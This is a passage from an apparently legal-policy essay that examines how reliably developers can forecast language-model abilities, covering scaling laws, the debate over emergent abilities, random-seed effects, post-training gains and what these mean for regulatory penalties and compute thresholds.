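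Most of these researchers also used a fixed training recipe, but developers change theirs between generations. Krajewski and colleagues tested only one modern design and no mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. When they replaced their mix of web text, mathematics and code with ordinary web text alone, scores on general questions still followed the curve, but scores on mathematics and code fell to the level of guessing. Hu and colleagues found that the logistic laws' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

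A programming mistake can matter more than the choice of scaling law. Pythia's developers released two versions of one model after correcting inconsistencies in their code, and Choshen and colleagues put the difference in loss between them at 40%. If better checks would have caught the mistake, a fine for missing a forecast by that much would punish an avoidable error rather than bad luck.

These scaling laws also leave out post-training, including reinforcement learning, which has its own scaling trends. Krajewski and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, as do Gadre and colleagues. A forecast that is accurate for the pretrained model may still be wrong for the version customers use.

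The tests are mostly public sets of questions on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, along with short programming tasks. None of them measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. A developer could apply the same methods to private tests of those abilities, but it would have fewer past results to fit, and small models would probably score close to zero over much of the curve.

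Patel and colleagues partly avoid the zeros by measuring how well a model predicts each next token in a correct solution, rather than asking it to solve the problem itself. The solution is written by an expert or a stronger model. A model that cannot yet solve a hard problem may still predict the important steps. Combinations of these measurements ranked the 18 models on the hard tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. In a separate experiment, the measurements helped forecast scores over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of other methods. To use this method to forecast biological weapons capabilities, someone would have to write correct solutions to the dangerous tasks and keep them secure. Even then, a regulator could not tell from a good ranking alone which models will cross a threshold.

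A regulator would also have trouble checking a developer's curve. In *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted power laws, the family of equations that includes the loss law. Most of the papers left out details needed to reproduce their work. The researchers also found that changing the equation, the training setup or the fitting procedure can alter a study's conclusions. Two careful developers could therefore start from similar small models and file different forecasts, and a regulator could not tell which was more reasonable without both developers' data and details of how they fitted their curves.

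## The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers forecast test scores by extending a trend from smaller models. They have no trend to extend when the smaller models all do no better than guessing and a larger one then does well. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often this happens and why. The claim that legal penalties for wrong forecasts mostly punish bad luck depends heavily on the answer.

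People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because "emergent" can mean abrupt, unforeseen or unforeseeable. An ability is abrupt if its score rises steeply over a small range of compute. It is unforeseen if nobody predicted it, and unforeseeable if no competent forecaster could have predicted it with the methods and data of the time. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when heated water boils, and a gradual improvement can surprise a company that never plotted it. Forecast error is irreducible only when the ability is unforeseeable.

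### The original curves

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, which has become the usual definition. Such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, but a forecaster might still extrapolate from some other measurement.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots eight examples of such abilities from five families of language models, with training compute on the horizontal axis. The scores stay close to random guessing, sometimes over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then rise well above it. The paper also lists the compute at which these and other abilities first appeared.

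| Ability | Model family | Training compute when it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling apart the meanings of a word | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

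The same ability can appear at different levels of compute in different model families. GPT-3 began to do short arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 tests where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because of better training data. A legal threshold in FLOP therefore can't mark the point where a particular ability appears.

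The Word in Context benchmark is an example of how experts can misread a flat curve. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given only one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model of about the same size. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

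The curves are good evidence that some abilities appeared abruptly, at least on the scores researchers were using, and that experts failed to foresee some of them. But they are weak evidence that these abilities were impossible to foresee. On six of the tests, Wei and colleagues found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling while their scores were still close to chance, though they couldn't use the loss to predict when the scores would start to rise.

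### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as models grow. The chance p of getting a token right is then e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly

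score = p^L = e^(−L·ℓ)

This assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. They aren't, as the researchers acknowledge, but the formula still produces curves with the same shape as the published ones.

The table applies the formula to an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
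| 76% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 84% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

If a developer's models improve from 76% to 80% to 84% accuracy per token, the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer falls by 0.4 at each step. The all-or-nothing score, which counts only fully correct answers, nearly triples over the same range. A model with 50% accuracy per token gets only about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and look on a graph as if it couldn't do the task.

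Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The GPT-3 models available to outsiders at the time also went from 6.7 billion parameters straight to 175 billion, so gradual improvement between those sizes would look like a jump.

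The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claims depended on one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the correct one. With about 40 scoring rules per test and ten model families, there were nearly 90,000 combinations in which someone could find a jump by chance. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image models, for instance by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly.

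This is a strong argument against treating every jump as unforeseeable, since in many cases a smooth quantity was there to extrapolate. But it doesn't make the score easy to forecast. Suppose a developer forecasts a per-token accuracy of 80% on a ten-token answer, and therefore a score of 11%. If the true accuracy is 76% or 84%, the score will be 6% or 17%. For small errors, the relative error in the score is about the relative error in per-token accuracy multiplied by the number of tokens, so here it is about ten times as large.

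Nearer the top of the curve, the errors are also large in percentage points. At 95% accuracy per token, an error of two points either way moves the score from 60% to 48% or 74%. The score is even more sensitive for a 100-token answer. A model with 99% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right 37% of the time, and one with 98% only 13% of the time. Forecasting per-token accuracy better would avoid some of this error.

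The paper shows how scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't use smaller models to forecast the score of a larger one. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. In early 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the best counterexamples to the metric argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in both languages, the models did no better than guessing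 until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so scores depended on the loss rather than the number of parameters.

The researchers repeated the two exam tests with continuous measures, which should have removed the threshold if scoring had caused it. One measure, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, stayed flat at losses above the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but this can happen without the model learning anything about the answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

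This weakens part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case, because they had shown that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappear when performance is measured with the Brier score. It doesn't affect their arithmetic results, which relied on counting wrong tokens.

A loss threshold makes an ability hard to foresee for the first developer to reach it, because scores stay flat across all earlier models. Once someone has found the threshold, later developers can estimate when their own models will cross it, but the estimate is useful only if their loss forecast is very accurate. In the earlier example of a loss law, the loss was 2.33 at 10²² FLOP and fell by 0.13 with the next tenfold increase in compute, so a model would cross a threshold of 2.2 at about 10²³ FLOP. If the loss forecast is off by 0.7%, the crossing could come between about 8 × 10²² and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. With an error of 4%, the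 range is about 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The first developer also has some evidence to work with. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning small models on a task can bring out an ability that they would otherwise show only at a larger scale. In some cases, this allowed the researchers to predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Many developers increase compute by more than that between generations, but the finding shows that they can sometimes measure progress toward an ability even when the performance curve is flat.

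Du and colleagues' findings also give some support to OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on perplexity, which is calculated from loss (a loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9). Their models did equally well whenever their losses were equal. But the researchers warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, and competing companies rarely train on the same text. They also say there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

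### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

The three researchers who made the metric argument later helped write *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which moderates their earlier position. The paper uses five model families and 12 multiple-choice tests to trace the calculation that turns a model's loss into a test score. Each step weakened the statistical relationship between the result and compute.

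Most of the difficulty in forecasting accuracy comes from the probabilities of the wrong options, which can make a larger model fail a question even as its loss improves. If the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 40% but that of one wrong option rises from 25% to 45%, the loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, yet the model switches to the wrong answer. A developer who forecasts only the probability of the correct option will miss this change, even if the forecast is accurate.

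This explains why forecasters have failed to predict so many multiple-choice scores. Whether they can predict them in future depends on whether the probabilities of wrong options also follow trends. The researchers found that these probabilities vary together with the probability of the correct option as compute grows, and they think scaling laws for wrong options might be possible. If they are right, some of this forecasting error is temporary. Developers who ignore wrong options are following normal practice today, but doing so might be careless in a few years.

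### The 39% figure and the replies to it

The evidence so far concerns abilities that researchers picked because they looked emergent or because the tests were popular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common irregular scaling is. They used the 46 tests in the study by Gadre and colleagues and counted a test as predictable if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tests (39%) were predictable.

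The researchers sorted the other 61%, or 28 tests, into five groups: scores that got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, had no trend, or were breakthroughs. Only the breakthroughs resemble the curves that started the dispute, so it would be a mistake to call the whole 61% emergent. Some breakthroughs follow an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat end but not random. The models were also small, so a test that showed no trend might show one with larger models.

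The researchers found different trends in similar experiments by different teams. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one team's models but followed a clean trend in another's. The teams' experiments differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one team's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of losses.

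The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. Under a limit based on perplexity, two companies' models could therefore have the same perplexity on the agreed text but quite different abilities.

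Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. They compare scaling laws to neural networks, which were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned how. Their results show that the usual methods fail to predict many trends and that a forecaster has to check each one, but they leave open whether better methods would succeed.

Krajewski and colleagues presented their direct method as an answer to this kind of pessimism. They compared their smooth curve with a more flexible one that allows a single break in the trend. The smooth curve was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 2.0 points against 2.5, but each curve was more accurate on six of the 12 tests. A developer would have to choose between them before knowing which would be more accurate. The smooth curve also can't show when an ability will first appear, because the fit left out runs that scored close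 to random guessing.

Two of the researchers behind the 39% figure returned to the subject in October 2026. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws for loss often seem to fail in small models because developers tune those models badly. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 they saw one but couldn't extrapolate it well, and with 256 the extrapolation was accurate. Small models are harder to tune than large ones, so trying too few settings on them does more harm than it seems.

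This matters for the complaint about luck, because it attributes some apparently random error to insufficient work. A regulator could ask how many settings a developer tried. But the finding concerns loss in models with up to 268 million parameters. The team still describes scores on particular tasks as irregular, and thinks better measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) focuses on the best performance that models can attain, which is closer than the average trend to what a safety regulator needs to know. Patel and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether earlier scaling laws for task scores hold on hard reasoning tests such as olympiad programming. Both the 39% figure and the more optimistic replies may therefore be weak evidence about the abilities that regulators worry about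 most.

### Abilities that depend on the random seed

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Developers normally train a large model with only one seed, so they don't find out what a different seed would have produced.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups: models that had learned a general method of addition and models that had not. The share that had learned one grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size might see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

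The researchers found the same split in language models taking MMLU. They replaced the last layer of two small Qwen models with random numbers, then trained each model further with 80 different random seeds. With one mixture of training data, the smaller model either learned to answer in the multiple-choice format or scored close to zero, depending on the seed. The larger model learned the format consistently. The smaller model's results still formed two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule had not created the split. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, includes such results among the jumps that remain under continuous measures, although other jumps become gradual.

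In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when the abilities appear during training. They tested ten seeds of each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some small models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The skill appeared suddenly, at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models.

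The team also found that the skill appeared when several parts of the model learned the right pattern of "attention", the mechanism language models use to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the skill appeared, most of the skill appeared there too. This explains why the skill appeared abruptly, but it does not yet provide advance warning, because the researchers had to take the patterns from the later version.

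Of all the evidence in the dispute, these experiments come closest to showing that an ability can be unforeseeable. If half of all seeds produce an ability at a given model size, a developer who predicts whether a model will have it will be wrong half the time, however careful they are. The developer can still honestly forecast a 50% chance, and because the probability changes gradually with size, they should be able to forecast it for other sizes too.

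It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models, because no company is going to train 80 copies of a frontier model to estimate a probability. The larger models in both studies acquired these particular skills more reliably, so luck matters less once models are well past the size at which a skill first becomes possible. The newest models may still depend on luck for skills that have only just become possible at their size, which are also the skills nobody has seen in a model before.

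### What the dispute implies for law

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues based their case for regulation partly on an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They acknowledged debate over how suddenly new capabilities appear. Their proposals included testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, letting outside experts examine them, and continuing to monitor them afterwards. None of these measures requires the developer to forecast the model's abilities correctly.

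The complaint about luck relies on the same premise to oppose penalties, and the two positions are compatible. If a developer cannot foresee an ability, fining it for failing to predict that ability is unfair, and exempting it from safeguards because it predicted the ability would not appear is unwise. The April 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have allowed such an exemption before training. Someone who strongly believes in emergence should object to that exemption at least as much as to the fine.

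The metric argument supports relying more on forecasts. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that there is no evidence that larger models become more than the sum of their parts. The institute's article suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed", which goes further than the paper did. But if the argument is even mostly right, a regulator can reduce surprises by asking developers to forecast a smooth measurement, such as the share of steps a model gets right, alongside the final score. The regulator would also have to insist on large tests, because a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

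Legal rules can't rest on the smooth measurement alone, because many harms are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that needs ten successful steps in a row follows the same arithmetic as a ten-token answer, and an attacker who fails at the ninth step may do no damage. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people care about, which may be a threshold. A duty based on such a threshold should allow for the larger error in forecasting the final score, even when the developer has forecast the individual steps well.

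If the results of the seed experiments also hold for large models, developers should state some forecasts as probabilities. When the random seed affects whether an ability appears, a flat "no" is a poor forecast even if it turns out to be correct.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes how sudden emergence is as a contested question. But both sides accept that loss falls fairly smoothly with scale and that all-or-nothing scores can jump while it does. Neither side treats a score of zero in small models as evidence that a larger one will also fail. The ability may not have appeared yet, as those who believe in emergence would say, or the test may be too coarse to detect it, as the metric argument holds. On either view, a developer that predicts a model will be safe only because its smaller models scored zero has made a mistake, and would have difficulty blaming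 a wrong prediction on bad luck.

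## Capability gains after pretraining

Forecasts from small training runs mostly describe the pretrained (base) model and leave out later gains from post-training and added software. The error depends on how large those gains are and how much of them the developer could have planned for or predicted.

### How a base model improves

Fine-tuning needs good examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and makes the model more likely to write text like them. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. In a common version, the model writes 16 answers to the same problem and a program marks each one 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the standard deviation. The result sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets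 about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this kind of training depends on the model solving a problem at least occasionally.

Tools make some abilities unnecessary, since a model with a search engine doesn't have to store every fact. Scaffolding is software that lets a model act in steps. It might prompt the model for a plan, send each step to a separate copy of the model, run the code that the copies write and return the error messages. Neither tools nor scaffolding require changes to the model's weights, though fine-tuning can teach a model to use a particular tool.

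A model can also perform better by using more computation per answer. It can reason at length before answering, or try many times and submit its most common answer. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an equation that accounts for repeated attempts as well as training compute, so a developer can allow for the gain from repeated attempts before training.

Before pretraining starts, a developer can decide how much reinforcement learning to do, which tools to connect and how long to let the model reason. The developer knows these plans much better than their effects, and the plans may change if someone publishes a better method while the model is training. The developer also can't know what software other people will write for the model.

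### Compute-equivalent gain

A 10-point improvement on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a 10-point improvement on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts such improvements into training compute. Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C, and a model without the technique would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute would.

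"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) surveyed techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some techniques greatly increased the compute needed for each answer.

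| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | the same |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | the same |
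| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding for an agent (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | the same |

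Many of these figures are minimums. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, did better on some tests than GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, but its exact size is unknown.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Each estimate also covers only the tasks tested. A calculator, for example, doesn't help a model write essays. The figures are now mostly of historical interest. Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step, so asking a new model to do so probably adds much less than it did in 2023. These estimates don't show whether newer techniques have larger or smaller effects.

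Some techniques work only once a model is large enough, and step-by-step reasoning has typically helped larger models more. A developer that measures a technique's benefit on small models may therefore underestimate its benefit for a large one.

### How far an unplanned gain moves a forecast

In the earlier example of the direct method, which fits a curve from compute to test scores, a developer forecast a score of 59% for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP. If a technique later gives the model a compute-equivalent gain of 5, it scores as if it had been trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 67% on the same curve. A gain of 20 would raise the score to 73%. If the law counts an error of more than 10 points as a miss, the forecast would miss with a gain of 20 but not with a gain of 5.

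The effect is larger where scores rise steeply. In the example of the two-step method, which forecasts loss and then the score, the model's forecast score was 63%. A fivefold gain would raise the score to about 74% and a twentyfold gain to about 81%, so the forecast would count as a miss in either case.

These errors assume that the developer expected no gain, which would be careless after years of such gains. If the developer in the first example had allowed for a tenfold gain, it would have forecast 70% and been off by only 3 percentage points, whether the true gain was fivefold or twentyfold. Only the difference between the expected and actual gain can be irreducible error.

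Gains after pretraining also bring forward the date when a model reaches a forecast score. For a company that quadruples its training compute every year, a gain equivalent to five times the compute brings that date forward by about 14 months, and a gain equivalent to twenty times the compute by a little over two years. An otherwise reasonable estimate of when a model will cross a threshold could easily be wrong as a result.

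Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. If improvements after pretraining helped a model on some task as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would do as well on it as an ordinary model trained with 10²⁶. The first figure is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the second is ten times the threshold. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining would lose their effectiveness as companies turned to reasoning systems. He thought the AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" might have to be read quite broadly to cover the new sources of ability. Reinforcement learning seems to fit the phrase fairly easily because it is training, but the computation a model uses to answer questions after training is much harder to include.

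### The best attainable score at a given compute

A developer could avoid forecasting the gain from each technique separately by measuring how well the best released models perform for their pretraining compute, after all their later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* takes this approach, using scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six tests. For each level of pretraining compute, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which they called a capability boundary, to these scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems.

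To test whether the boundary lasts, researchers divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next. If it hadn't moved, about 98% of the newer models would score at or below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four tests, but more newer models than expected scored above the boundary on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. These shares don't measure how far above the boundary the models scored.

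The later periods were only three months long, so this is weak evidence about a two-year forecast. The researchers also tested about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026. The older boundary still held for the best of these models on most tests, and the main exceptions were again on MATH.

For models with 13 billion parameters, a related estimate of the attainable score on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, an exam that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These gains can't all be attributed to later training, because two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text. When the researchers compared models by pretraining compute instead, the recent improvement on MATH was mostly among the models that had used the most compute.

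Base models were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A forecast from pretraining compute is therefore more reliable for a model's knowledge than for its reasoning. Breaking into a computer network probably depends more on reasoning over many steps than on knowledge, so a developer forecasting that ability should allow for a larger gain after pretraining.

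### What repeated attempts bring out

Testers can look for some of the later gains by giving the base model many attempts at each question. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, allowed models up to 1,024 attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 20% with one attempt, 43% with 16 and 63% with 1,024. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, it solved 32% with one attempt but only 60% with 1,024.

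Reinforcement learning made the model succeed more often but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. A developer that gave the base model one attempt at each problem would have missed most of what it could do, while 1,024 attempts would have shown, before reinforcement learning began, that the model could already solve most of the problems.

This doesn't work for every task. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 67% after the same training. A model may also be able to solve a question that it has failed 1,024 times in a row. Cheng and colleagues calculate that its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

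Multiple-choice tests are no use for measuring what a model gains from repeated attempts, because someone guessing blindly among four options would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. In real misuse, a person also needs a way to tell which attempt worked. A hacker may find out at once whether a break-in has succeeded, so repeated attempts are a realistic threat there. Someone trying to make a pathogen might need weeks of laboratory work to check each answer.

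### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers have sharply increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase at more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The 2025 and 2026 research suggests that the results of this training are fairly predictable on the kind of task a model trains on. The complaint that penalties punish bad luck would be much stronger if nobody could predict these results.

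Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 65%, a B of 1.5 and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), the curve gives about 43% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 61% after 50,000 and 64% after 100,000.

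The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 100%. A forecaster who used a power law, the kind of equation that works for pretraining, could therefore have overestimated the ceiling by about 35 points. Three repeated runs of a shorter version suggested a margin of error of about 2 points for the ceiling. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 45,000.

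These forecasts are good, but they cover only a twofold to threefold increase in compute and start from results of the same run. They can also start after the score has begun to flatten, as in the worked example, where the second 50,000 GPU-hours add less than 3 points. A developer can use this method at a checkpoint during reinforcement learning, but not before pretraining.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. When the researchers increased the numerical precision of one part of the calculation, the estimated ceiling of an early recipe rose from 52% to 61%. Their first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. As in pretraining, a curve fitted to one recipe may not hold for another.

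Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came closer to a forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on mathematics and fitted

ln F = −k · ln C + E

where F is the share of problems the model gets wrong, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and k and E depend on the model's size. If k is 0.1 and a model gets 50% of problems wrong, ten times the compute would reduce that to about 40%. Using models with up to 32 billion parameters, the researchers forecast how quickly a 72-billion-parameter model would improve, and the forecast closely matched the result. They report that the equation explains more than 99% of the variation in their results. This is an impressive fit, but it doesn't tell a regulator how many points a forecast is likely to be off. The developer also needs the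 model's score before reinforcement learning, which would have to come from a forecast of pretraining.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The loss after pretraining predicted a model's puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. The researchers could combine the relationship between loss and score with an ordinary scaling law for loss to estimate the final score from the model's size, the amount of pretraining data and the compute for reinforcement learning, all of which a developer chooses in advance.

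In principle, a developer could file such a forecast before pretraining. So far the evidence comes from chess models with up to a billion parameters and one language model trained on mathematics, which showed a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues also left the hardest puzzles out of their overall scores because the models rarely solved them. OpenAI similarly left the hardest programming problems out of its GPT-4 forecast.

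The longest extrapolation comes from video games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, for runs with up to about 100 times as much compute as those used to make the forecasts. The AI players' relative strength, measured by ratings like Elo in chess, was much easier to predict than their average score. These players were not language models, so the result mainly shows that reinforcement learning isn't inherently unpredictable across large increases in compute.

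### Tasks outside the training

Forecasts of gains from reinforcement learning are much less reliable on tasks the model didn't train on. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on 1,000 problems set aside from the same collection as the training problems. They also saw scores rise on a separate mathematics competition, but left a full study of other tasks to future work. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved performance on code and science, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

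Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows their scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |

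Both models improved at mathematics, but their performance on planning and tool use changed in opposite directions. A developer that used one model to forecast the other would have predicted the wrong direction of change for those two skills.

The researchers also fitted curves to the first 200 steps of the Qwen training and extended them to step 350, nearly double the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for programming and planning. For a Qwen model trained on both mathematics and code, the estimated ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps, though both curves fitted the early results well. A regulator shouldn't rely heavily on anyone's estimate of a ceiling for that test when such a minor choice can change it by 10 points.

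Responsible developers presumably don't reward their models for designing pathogens, so reinforcement learning will usually affect that ability as a side effect of training on something else. Forecasts are weakest for such side effects. Developers may be able to forecast skill at cyberattacks better, because it is closer to programming, which they do train.

A lower score after training doesn't always mean the model has lost the ability. In one example from the ToolUse test, the Qwen model still made the correct call after its mathematics training. It then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. A few lines of code to stop the model after its first call would recover the correct answer.

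### Gains the developer controls and gains it doesn't

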